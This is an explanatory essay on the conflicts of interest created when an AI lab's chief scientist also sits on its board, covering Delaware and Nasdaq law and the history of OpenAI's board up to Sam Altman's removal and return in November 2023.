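# Chief scientists on the boards of AI labs: conflicts of interest when a director is also a senior researcher

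## What a board does and why a chief scientist's seat on it creates a conflict

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company or nonprofit. It appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay and can dismiss them. The chief scientist of an AI lab holds its most senior research post and normally reports to the chief executive. Some labs, including OpenAI, have also given their chief scientist a board seat. In 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a director to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive he reported to. The law permits this arrangement, but it creates a conflict of interest because the chief scientist oversees their own boss and helps judge their own work.

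### What directors do and what they owe

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its statute is the usual starting point. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In most companies, officers run the business day to day under the board's direction. Directors meet a handful of times a year and keep only a few decisions for themselves, such as choosing the chief executive, setting top executives' pay, and approving large deals and new shares. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, a majority of the seats makes a quorum and a majority of the directors present carries a motion, so on a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can bind the company.

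Each director owes the organisation two duties. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before voting, and Delaware courts treat only gross negligence as a breach. The duty of loyalty requires them to act for the organisation and its purpose, not for personal gain. A Delaware company's charter may free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care but not the duty of loyalty, which is why so much of the case law concerns conflicts of interest.

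A director's duty of loyalty depends on the organisation's legal form, which varies among AI labs. Directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders, while directors of a nonprofit owe it to the charitable purpose. Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Courts give them considerable discretion in doing so. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes the *Drakes Landing* case, in which stockholders objected to how a committee of directors had treated their financial interests. They did not challenge how the committee had weighed the other interests, and the court dismissed the claims.

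An inside director is also an employee of the organisation, and an outside director is not. An independent director is an outside director with no material financial, family or business tie to the organisation, as the applicable rule defines such ties. A chief scientist who resigned last spring and kept the board seat is an outside director, but not an independent one under the stock-exchange rules set out below.

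### A reporting line that closes on itself

Authority in a company normally runs from the board to the chief executive, and from the chief executive to the heads of department. A chief scientist who sits on the board reports to the chief executive but also helps oversee them. The chief executive has much more power in this relationship, because they can change the chief scientist's budget, staff or bonus at any time, while the chief scientist has only one vote among several on whether the chief executive keeps the job and may never have occasion to cast it.

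The chief executive usually cannot remove a chief scientist from the board. In a Delaware stock corporation, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director (generally only for cause if the directors serve staggered terms), whereas officers serve on terms set by the bylaws or the board. A chief scientist who is fired can therefore remain a director and evaluate the person who fired them. Companies often prevent this with a contract that requires employees to resign from the board when they leave their job.

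### Six conflicts

A chief scientist's seat on the board creates at least six conflicts that call for different remedies. The hypothetical lab used here is a private Delaware company whose seven directors are the chief executive, the chief scientist and five outsiders.

Self-review means judging, as a director, work that one did or supervised as an employee. The chief scientist's group designed and ran the tests behind the lab's claim that a new model is safe, and the chief scientist votes on whether the board should accept that claim. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers and employees report within their expertise, so the five outside directors may properly rely on the chief scientist's report. But if they also treat the chief scientist's vote as further reason to accept the claim, they are counting the same opinion twice.

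A head of research also competes with colleagues for staff and compute (processor time for training and running models). For example, a chief scientist on the board might vote for an annual budget that moves a fifth of the lab's processors from the product group to research, while the head of product has no vote.

A chief scientist's dependence on the chief executive for their job is harder to see, because it mostly leads them to stay silent. For example, a chief scientist might doubt the chief executive's account of a delayed safety review but not question it, because the chief executive will decide the research bonuses the following week.

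The chief scientist is also the person most likely to become chief executive if the job falls vacant. When the outside directors ask how the chief executive is doing, this rivalry tends to make the chief scientist's answer harsher, while dependence on the chief executive tends to make it more lenient. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, and the outside directors have no good way of telling which one shaped the answer.

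Equity can also create a conflict when a director has a duty to something besides the share price, as in a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation. A chief scientist whose wealth is mostly in the lab's shares votes on whether to postpone a release, even though the price of the next funding round depends on it. In an ordinary company, owning shares is often a point in favour of giving the chief scientist a seat, since it ties a director's fortunes to those of the stockholders.

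The sixth conflict arises when the chief scientist learns something in confidence in one role that matters to the other. Suppose that two days before the board votes on a release, a researcher tells the chief scientist, as a friend, that the team skipped part of a safety test. The chief scientist might keep that private as a colleague, but may have to tell the rest of the board as a director. The same problem occurs with the board's secrets, because a director who learns that the board may close a research group cannot warn the people in it, even while working with them every day.

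### The case for the seat

Two arguments nevertheless favour putting a chief scientist on the board. First, outside directors with careers in finance or law may lack the technical knowledge to tell a thorough evaluation of a model from a superficial one. Second, outside directors learn about the lab largely through the chief executive, whom they are supposed to judge. A chief scientist on the board hears the same presentation and can tell them if it is wrong.

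The second argument is the better one for giving the chief scientist a seat. A board can get much of the technical knowledge by inviting the chief scientist to present, but a guest comes when asked, often by the chief executive, and leaves before the discussion. A director is entitled to the board's papers and can speak on any item. Unfortunately, the chief scientist's dependence on the chief executive weakens this benefit most, because speaking freely can mean contradicting their boss in front of the board. Economists have modelled this trade-off formally.

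### Delaware's rule on interested directors

Delaware law neither bars employees from the board nor orders a conflicted director to leave the room. Section 144 of the corporation law instead lists the conditions under which a deal between a company and one of its own directors or officers is safe from attack in court. The legislature rewrote it in March 2025. The old section only kept a court from voiding a deal because of the conflict, as the law firm BCLP's *Delaware Adopts Safe Harbors for Conflicted Transactions* (2025) explains, whereas the new one protects directors from claims that they breached their duties. A court may now neither block the deal nor award damages against a director or officer on account of the conflict if any one of these holds:

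- The board or a committee knows the material facts, and a majority of its disinterested directors then serving approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors has to approve or recommend it.
- The disinterested stockholders approve it by a majority of the votes they cast, in an informed and uncoerced vote.
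- The deal is fair to the company and its stockholders.

A director is disinterested if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it, and have no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest is material if it gives the director a benefit, or spares them a harm, that the company and its stockholders do not generally share and that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. A relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair that objectivity, and the statute includes employment in its list of relationships. If the board votes on a grant of shares to the chief executive, the chief scientist gains nothing from it but works for the person who does. On a plain reading, a court could find that the chief scientist is not disinterested, though it would have to look at the actual relationship and not only the organisation chart.

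A conflicted director may still attend, count towards the quorum and vote, and the deal keeps its protection if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it. If the chief executive and the chief scientist both have a conflict, five disinterested directors remain, and three of them have to vote yes, however the two insiders vote.

Deals with a controlling stockholder have to meet stricter conditions. The term covers anyone with a majority of the votes. It also covers someone with a third of the votes who has as much power in practice as a majority holder and has authority over the company's management, which could include a founder who runs the lab.

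The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments against a constitutional challenge on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, according to the law firm Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, first applied the new text in June. In *Ayers v. Foley*, a stockholder challenged a $50 million share grant to a company's founder and chairman and the pay the directors had awarded themselves. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed only part of the case, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026).

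The decision in *Ayers* depended on a presumption in the new section. If a listed company's board has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, a court presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party, and only "substantial and particularized facts" can rebut this. Ra (2026), in *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144*, notes that the court applied the presumption beyond the safe harbours, to the question of whether directors are impartial enough to decide if the company should sue. An employee cannot pass the exchange's test, so a chief scientist never gets the presumption, and giving them a board seat leaves one fewer for a director who could.

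### Nasdaq's test and California's cap

Under Nasdaq's Listing Rule 5605, a director is not independent if the company employs them or has employed them in the past three years. The same applies to a director who received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months of that period, excluding board fees and a few other items. The rule also excludes close relatives of executive officers, and partners and executives of firms that do substantial business with the company. Any other director counts as independent only if the board finds that no other relationship would interfere with their independent judgement.

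A majority of a Nasdaq-listed company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit and compensation committees. They also control nominations to the board and meet regularly without the other directors. A chief scientist is an employee and therefore not independent, so he or she may sit on the board but not on the compensation committee, which handles the chief executive's pay.

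Rule 5615 exempts a company from much of this if a single person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a "controlled company" doesn't need a majority of independent directors or independent control of pay or nominations, but it must keep the audit committee and the separate meetings. A founder with special voting shares could therefore fill most of the board with the lab's own researchers. Delaware's threshold for control is lower, so a founder who runs the company with 40% of the votes may count as a controlling stockholder in a Delaware court even though the company gets no exemption from Nasdaq.

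Under California Corporations Code section 5227, no more than 49% of the directors of a public benefit nonprofit may be "interested persons". The term covers anyone the corporation is paying for services rendered in the previous twelve months, whether as an employee or a contractor, and many of their relatives. Reasonable fees for serving as a director do not count. The cap allows three interested persons on a board of seven but only two on a board of six, because three would be half. It applies only to nonprofits formed under that part of California's code, so it does not cover one with offices in San Francisco and a Delaware charter.

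A court can correct a breach by ordering the election of more directors, a larger board or the removal of some members, but the corporation's past transactions stay valid. Fellow directors are among those who may sue over a breach, and they may also sue over self-dealing. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) held for the California Supreme Court that a director who has brought a self-dealing case can continue it after losing the seat, so a board cannot end the lawsuit by voting the plaintiff out.

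### Five votes

Recusal means taking no part in the discussion or vote on a matter in which one has a personal interest. The law gives the hypothetical lab's chief scientist stronger reason to recuse on some motions than on others.

A chief scientist is a party to the deal that sets their own pay, so they cannot be disinterested in it. Section 144 does not forbid them to vote, but their vote would not count toward approval by the disinterested directors and might give a plaintiff grounds for complaint, so any lawyer would advise leaving the room. Fees for serving on the board are a different problem, because every director who receives them has the same interest and too few others may be left to decide. Delaware courts ordinarily require directors who set their own fees to prove that the process and the amount were fair. National Law Review's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced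 Director Safeguards* (2026) discusses this requirement in connection with *Ayers*.

A vote on compute for the chief scientist's team is a less clear conflict, because the lab is moving its own property between departments and no director is the other party to a transaction. Unless the chief scientist's bonus depends on the outcome, section 144 probably does not apply, and a court would most likely treat the decision as ordinary business judgement. Good practice is for the chief scientist to make the case for the request, answer questions and then leave the room, as any other head of department would.

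When a board decides whether to release a model, the chief scientist stands to gain prestige and perhaps some increase in the value of their shares, but most stockholders would share the increase, and prestige is hardly a transaction. The law does not require recusal, and insisting on it would deprive the board of the person who knows most about the model. It seems better for the chief scientist to join the discussion but abstain from the vote, and for the board to get a second assessment from people who do not report to the chief scientist. A bonus payable on release would change this recommendation, because it is a personal benefit of the kind that section 144 covers.

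If the lab issues new shares to an investor, every existing holder's stake shrinks in the same proportion, so the chief scientist has no special interest. But if the lab arranges for employees to sell their own shares to that investor, the chief scientist may make a great deal of money and ought to recuse. The chief executive will probably be selling too. If two of the outside directors are also selling, four of the seven directors have a conflict, and to qualify for the first safe harbour the board has to send the matter to a committee of at least two of the remaining three.

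The last vote is on dismissing the chief executive. Choosing and removing officers is part of a board's ordinary work, and no rule in the Delaware statute bars the chief scientist from voting. A chief scientist who expects to take over, even for a few months, could gain something no other director would, and should stay out of the decision. One who does not expect to take over is still affected by the outcome, since the current chief executive will either stay and remember how the chief scientist voted, or be replaced by someone with other plans for research. But this is also the vote on which the outside directors most need to hear from someone who sees the chief executive at work every day. On a board of seven, a reasonable compromise is for the chief scientist to disclose the interest and speak, but not vote. On a smaller board, the motion may fail without the chief scientist's vote, so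 abstaining would decide the matter in the chief executive's favour.

### Where recusal stops working

Recusal is harder than it sounds, even for a single deal. *Dodiya v. Franklin* (Will, August 2026) concerned the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, to a company belonging to the father of Whole Earth's chief executive, Michael Franklin. According to the plaintiff's allegations, which a judge takes as true at that stage of a case, Franklin had leaked confidential documents to his father's firm before it made its bid in June 2023. He recused himself when the bid came in, but refused to sign a promise not to seek or share information about the sale. The board put him on leave, and in October he resigned as chief executive but remained a director.

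That same month he received a packet of board papers, including the mandate of the committee handling the bid and an update on the investigation into his own leak. A week later he attended a meeting at which the committee reported on his father's offer. The company then told its stockholders that he had received no information about the process. Although she dismissed the claims against most of the directors, Will found it conceivable that the board had been grossly negligent and declined to apply section 144's protection for the time being. Recusing a director does little good if he still receives the board's papers on the matter.

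A well-run board could have prevented all of that, because the sale had a beginning and an end and the board knew which papers concerned it. A chief scientist's dependence on the chief executive is harder to isolate. It bears on the budget, the strategy, the release schedule, the chief executive's pay and every assessment of how the lab is doing. Stepping out for all of these discussions would leave the chief scientist with almost nothing to do as a director, but staying would bring the conflict into every meeting. Besides influencing votes, this dependence leads a cautious employee to leave some questions unasked.

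It might help if the outside directors, rather than the chief executive alone, decided the chief scientist's pay and dismissal, though that would weaken the chief executive's authority over the research department. The outside directors could also meet regularly without any employees present, as Nasdaq requires of listed companies. They could then talk freely about the chief executive and the chief scientist, who would both keep their votes.

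## OpenAI from 2015 to October 2023: how employees came to hold half the board seats

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit to develop artificial intelligence for the public's benefit. Ilya Sutskever led its research from the beginning but probably had no board seat for most of the first two years. By March 2019 three employees were directors, and the number stayed at three until November 2023. Their share rose to half because three outside directors left in the first five months of 2023 and the board did not replace them.

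### When Sutskever became a director

Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, planned to put Sutskever on its board. In an email to Elon Musk on November 20, 2015, published by OpenAI (2024), Altman wrote that the directors would be himself, Musk and Sutskever, and that the board would elect two outsiders. He added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

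OpenAI did not follow this plan. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which reached California's attorney general on August 28, lists three directors: Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, an employee who was then OpenAI's president. The attached bylaws took effect in January 2016 and contain no clause on dangerous technology. They let the directors elect and remove one another, and allow up to seven seats without limiting how many employees may hold. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports four founding directors, possibly because it includes Jonathan Levy, the secretary and treasurer.

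The earliest confirmation of Sutskever's seat is a February 20, 2018 post announcing that Musk was leaving the board (OpenAI, 2018). It named the remaining directors as Altman, Sutskever, Greg Brockman (chief technology officer), and Holden Karnofsky (who ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy). If the registration form was up to date, Sutskever had joined within the preceding six months.

The tax returns don't show when Sutskever joined the board. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the names and pay from the returns, lists him as research director every year from 2016 to 2021. That was his job title, and it appears even in years when he was certainly on the board. But the 2017 return lists Brockman and Karnofsky as directors, and neither was on the August form. The board must have grown late that year, and Sutskever may well have joined with them.

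Employees therefore held half the seats on what was only a four-member board as early as February 2018. Brockman and Sutskever drew salaries from OpenAI, but Altman did not, even though OpenAI's 2018 tax return lists him as president.

### The 2019 board and the departures of 2023

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which the nonprofit's board would control (OpenAI, 2019). Brockman and Sutskever wrote the announcement, which listed eight directors. Three were employees of the new company, namely Altman (its chief executive), Brockman and Sutskever. The five non-employees were Karnofsky; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink. The original bylaws allowed fewer than eight directors, so the board must have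 raised the limit by then.

Zilis's place on that list is doubtful. The tax returns for 2018 and 2019 list Sue Yoon as a director instead, and Zilis first appears in the 2020 return. The returns are probably more reliable than the web page, which OpenAI could have edited later. Either way, the board had five outsiders.

Karnofsky left in 2021, and two people joined: Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Will Hurd, a former congressman from Texas. That brought the board to nine. Hoffman then left the board on February 6, 2023, Zilis on February 25 and Hurd on May 31, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the annual form that American charities file.

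| Date | Employees on the board | Outside directors | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Clark | Altman, Musk | 1–2 |
| February 20, 2018 | Brockman, Sutskever | Altman (unpaid), Karnofsky | 2–2 |
| March 11, 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Yoon or Zilis | 3–5 |
| End of 2020 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Zilis | 3–5 |
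| End of 2022 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis | 3–6 |
| February 7, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis | 3–5 |
| February 26, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hurd, McCauley, Toner | 3–4 |
| June 1, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 3–3 |

Hoffman said he was leaving because his investments in other AI companies might conflict with his duties at OpenAI. Zilis, who had acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI in 2017, left shortly before Musk founded a competitor, xAI, in March. Hurd announced a run for president in June. Hoffman's resignation removed his own conflict of interest, but it increased the share of the board made up of the chief executive and people who worked for him.

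The even split also made the empty seats harder to fill. The directors elect new directors by a majority of those present, so with all six attending, a candidate needed four votes, and neither the employees nor the outsiders could fill a seat without a vote from the other group. The New York Times reported in November 2023, citing people familiar with the board, that the directors had considered several candidates and failed to agree on one.

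### Was the board still "majority independent"?

In 2023, OpenAI said on the web page about its structure that most of its directors were independent. It said these directors held no equity and that Altman's only stake was a small, indirect one through a Y Combinator fund.

The tax return provides a check on the first claim because it reports how many voting directors were independent at the end of the year. A director is not independent if the charity or a related organisation pays them as an officer or employee, or pays them more than $10,000 for other work. Reasonable fees for serving on the board do not count. OpenAI's return for 2022 reports six independent directors out of nine, which matches the six outsiders. By the same test, the board still had an independent majority of four to three in spring 2023, and lost it when Hurd left.

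OpenAI's annual returns show a board that went from two-thirds independent to entirely independent, with no record of the six months in between when it lacked an independent majority. By the end of 2023 the board had three members, all independent, because most of the old directors had left in November.

OpenAI's return for 2020 also lists only four of the eight directors as independent, although five were not employees. The form does not identify the non-employee who was not independent, but it was very likely Zilis. The nonprofit paid her $200,000 that year for an average of ten hours' work a week, while the other outside directors averaged three hours and received nothing.

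The claim can be defended for the summer of 2023 only if "independent" means holding no direct equity. Altman would then count, making four of the six directors independent. But a chief executive is not independent of management under any usual definition, including the one on the tax form. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) states that most of the directors who removed Altman were independent and had no interest in the for-profit companies. That is correct, because it was true of three of the four who voted to remove him, but it does not describe the full board.

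California's 49% cap on interested persons would have allowed only two on a board of six, but it did not apply to OpenAI, a Delaware corporation that had only registered with California's attorney general. OpenAI's bylaws include some safeguards for years in which it must report to the attorney general, such as a ban on staff serving on the audit committee, but they set no similar limit for the board itself.

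Even if the cap had applied, it might not have covered the three employees, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The cap covers people whom the corporation pays, and in 2022 and 2023 the nonprofit paid them nothing. Their salaries came from the companies it controlled. A court might have disregarded this arrangement, but the wording is open to dispute.

### The 2019 rule on stakes and votes

Investors and employees could hold stakes in OpenAI LP, with a limit on how much they could earn. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their investment, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. This gave directors who worked there a financial interest in a company that they were supposed to run for a charitable purpose, so OpenAI announced a rule with two parts:

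- Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time.
- Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision to pay them money.

Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes, so the limit fell as the board shrank, from four on a board of nine to two on a board of six. Brockman and Sutskever both had stakes, so from June 2023 no other director could hold one.

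It is not entirely clear whether a third director held a stake. According to OpenAI's 2023 return, three of the directors or officers it lists took part in an equity plan that year, but it does not specify which three. If Altman had been one of them, half the board would have held stakes and OpenAI would have broken its own rule. He is said to have had no direct equity, so the third person was more likely Clark, who was by then secretary and treasurer and no longer a director.

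The second part of the rule was stricter than Delaware law in that it barred conflicted directors from voting, which Section 144 allows. It also applied to a stake of any size. But Brockman and Sutskever did not explain who would decide that a matter "may conflict" with the mission. A payout to employees clearly qualifies, and the release date of a profitable model or the dismissal of a chief executive whom investors admire arguably does too. Read broadly, the rule would have kept Sutskever from voting on many of the questions for which a board most needs a scientist.

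The rule also covered only equity. A director without a stake could vote on anything, even if they were the chief executive or an employee whose job depended on the chief executive. If the six directors of 2023 had voted on a payout to employees, the rule would have excluded Brockman and Sutskever but allowed Altman to vote alongside the three outside directors.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Sutskever testified that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The article values the for-profit arm at $850 billion. Brockman's shares were worth around $30 billion. In the autumn of 2023, the company's reported value was $80 billion to $90 billion, according to Aprill and colleagues. Sutskever's stake would have been worth roughly $700 million then if he had held the same fraction of the company,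 though later grants and funding rounds will have changed his share.

The equity also increased his dependence on Altman. According to the return for 2023, these interests generally vest only if the holder stays in the job. A chief scientist who lost his post could therefore lose his salary and any unvested equity.

### Director, chief scientist and co-leader of Superalignment

In the summer of 2023 Sutskever was a director of the OpenAI nonprofit and chief scientist under Altman. On July 5 he also became co-leader, with the alignment researcher Jan Leike, of a new team called Superalignment, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. According to the nonprofit's tax return for 2023, he worked an average of five hours a week for the nonprofit and 35 for its related companies, which paid him $300,000.

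These roles led employees on the board to review their own work. In its return for 2020, for example, OpenAI presented GPT-3 and several other research projects as accomplishments of the charity, and it gave every director a copy before filing. Sutskever therefore shared responsibility for an official account of his own department's achievements. Nobody has suggested that the account was wrong. The outside directors could read it too, but few of them had the training to question it.

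A safeguard on his pay lapsed at the nonprofit without anyone abolishing it. OpenAI's *Schedule O* for 2018, an annex to that year's return, describes a committee of disinterested directors that sets the pay of top managers and other key employees, using data on comparable jobs. This makes a chief scientist less dependent on the chief executive. In the return for 2023, OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether independent people had reviewed such pay, and explained that a related organisation had paid it. Disinterested directors may still have had a say inside that organisation, but the nonprofit no longer reported any review of its own.

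The Superalignment team made competition for compute an issue for the board. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years. This was a fixed amount, so if OpenAI's total compute tripled, the team's share would fall below 7% of the new total. OpenAI did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. An even division would give the team 5% of the 2023 total each year, but OpenAI could also have kept most of it for the end.

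The team does not seem to have received its share. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had been "struggling for compute" in the preceding months. Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported the same month that the team never received close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and published no figures that would settle the matter. Leike's statement is the stronger evidence because he signed it and led the team, though it gives no amounts and mainly concerns the months after October 2023. There is hardly any evidence about the first three months of the project.

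The conflict existed from the day of the announcement, however much compute the team received. Sutskever needed compute from Altman, whose performance as chief executive he judged as a director. A refusal could have turned him against Altman, and a generous allocation could have made him more lenient. He also had a legitimate reason to raise the matter with the board, since a broken promise about safety research bears on the nonprofit's mission. The other directors could have asked someone outside the team to report how much compute it had received.

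The conflict over confidential information is harder to document because it rarely appears in filings. A researcher who complained to Sutskever about Altman was talking to a colleague who also sat on the six-person board that could dismiss Altman. Sutskever passed on such complaints to the outside directors in a memo shortly before the November 2023 vote.

### Pachocki's promotion and the accounts of motive

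Jakub Pachocki was a research lead at OpenAI in 2018 and, according to ProPublica, earned $416,667 that year, more than twice Sutskever's salary of $175,000. Observer reports that he was director of research before he succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024.

Only press reports describe when Pachocki was promoted to director of research and what the promotion meant for Sutskever. The New York Times reported in November 2023, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the promotion was recent and moved Pachocki from a rank below Sutskever to one alongside him. Some accounts said Sutskever felt slighted. If so, the episode shows how a chief scientist can depend on the chief executive. Altman could change Sutskever's standing by promoting a colleague, an ordinary management decision that needs no board vote.

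Other reports gave a different motive. Fortune (2023), citing anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, reported that Altman and Sutskever disagreed over how quickly to turn AI research into commercial products and how to limit harm to the public. A director with that concern would be doing his duty, since the nonprofit's stated mission was to develop AI safely. None of these accounts suggested that Sutskever wanted Altman's job, so there is little sign of a rivalry over succession.

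All of these reports appeared after Altman's removal, when people on both sides had reasons to explain it in their own favour. Sutskever could also have had both motives, believing that OpenAI was moving too fast and resenting the promotion of a colleague who was helping it to do so. The outside directors could not see which mattered more to him, and he may not have known himself. They could have asked him to disclose the changes in his position and the state of his team's compute before relying on his opinion of Altman, and then checked his answers with other executives.

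## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Altman returned five days later. By then Sutskever had signed a letter calling on the whole board, himself included, to resign.

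For two years, most public knowledge of these events came from unnamed sources. The main participants then testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever gave a deposition on October 1, 2025, and part of the transcript is public. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) describes the thousands of pages that the court unsealed in January 2026, including partial depositions of Altman, Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023. The jury heard testimony from all of them in April and May 2026.

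Sutskever had reason to go easy on OpenAI and Altman when he testified, because he still held a stake in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman therefore deserves somewhat more weight than his criticism of the board that removed him.

### From a conversation with Toner to a 52-page memo

Sutskever said in the deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because he saw no chance of success while most of the directors were "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the trial he confirmed that he had considered it for a year and said he had discussed the idea with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The headline probably overstates the time he spent on the evidence, because he said in the deposition that he put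 the document together after the outside directors asked for it.

Sutskever had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023 and saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. Then he went to Toner with his concerns about how Altman managed people. In video testimony, Toner said that his coming to her was a starting point for the decision to remove Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever then talked with all three outside directors. Either D'Angelo or the three together asked whether he had screenshots to support his account, but he could not remember which.

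Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear". He also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman. Lawyers hold copies, but its contents are not public.

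Sutskever later said that when he wrote the memo about Altman, he thought the appropriate action was "termination." He collected the evidence, recommended the removal and voted for it, and he told Altman the news himself, according to Fortune (2023). An executive without a board seat could have collected the evidence and recommended the removal, but would have had to leave the decision to the board.

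### Why the outside directors needed his vote

With all six directors attending, a motion needed four votes. Altman and Brockman were not going to vote for their own removal, so the three outside directors needed Sutskever's vote.

Recusal would not have resolved Sutskever's conflict of interest. Three directors out of six are not a quorum under Delaware's default rule, so without Sutskever the outside directors could have acted only at a meeting that Altman or Brockman chose to attend. If Sutskever had attended as the fourth director and abstained, the other three votes would have been a majority of those present, which would have been enough unless the bylaws required more. But the removal would still have depended on his attendance, and the other directors present would have known that he had come to make the vote possible.

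On the nine-member board of December 2022, Sutskever could have told the six outside directors what he knew, answered their questions and abstained, because they needed only five votes to pass a motion. After the departures of early 2023, the outside directors no longer had enough votes to pass one on their own.

| Date | Directors | Votes needed if all attend | Outside directors | Outside votes to spare |
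|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| February 7, 2023 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| February 26, 2023 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| June 1, 2023 | 6 | 4 | 3 | One short |

The larger board would not necessarily have removed Altman. The six outside directors had only one vote to spare, so if two of them had sided with Altman, the other four would have needed Sutskever's vote. He testified that he had been waiting for a board less likely to side with Altman, and that a run of departures produced one. Those departures made the removal possible in his view, but they also meant that it required his vote.

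Sutskever had nearly helped to reduce the number of outside directors further. In October 2023 Toner published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a competitor. He thought this was a strange thing for an OpenAI director to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and testified that he had expressed support for the idea at least at one point. If she had left, employees would have outnumbered outside directors by three to two. A motion to remove Altman would then have needed three votes, exactly the number that Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley had between them.

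Within weeks, Sutskever went from supporting Toner's departure to voting with her. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been telling Altman what Altman wanted to hear. Either way, the outside directors needed to know about those conversations. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out. That made Sutskever, who had written a memo about other people's complaints, a witness to one of the board's own.

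### What the memo rested on

Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever what he had done to check Murati's information. OpenAI stood to gain if the memo looked careless, but Sutskever's own answers were damaging.

| Claim in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Who else could have confirmed it | Did he ask them? |
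|---|---|---|---|
| Altman lied to Murati about a lawyer's view of a safety review | Murati | Jason Kwon, the lawyer | No |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating Brad Lightcap, another executive | Lightcap | No |
| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman | No |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between the two | No |
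| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Pachocki | Not stated |

Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo. He had fully believed what Murati told him.

The first claim in the table concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. The deployment safety board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, was supposed to review new models before release. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Altman had told Murati the legal department saw no need for this review, and that Kwon contradicted him when she asked. If the report is right, Altman had misled a senior executive about a safety check, a very serious charge for the directors of a safety-minded charity to consider.

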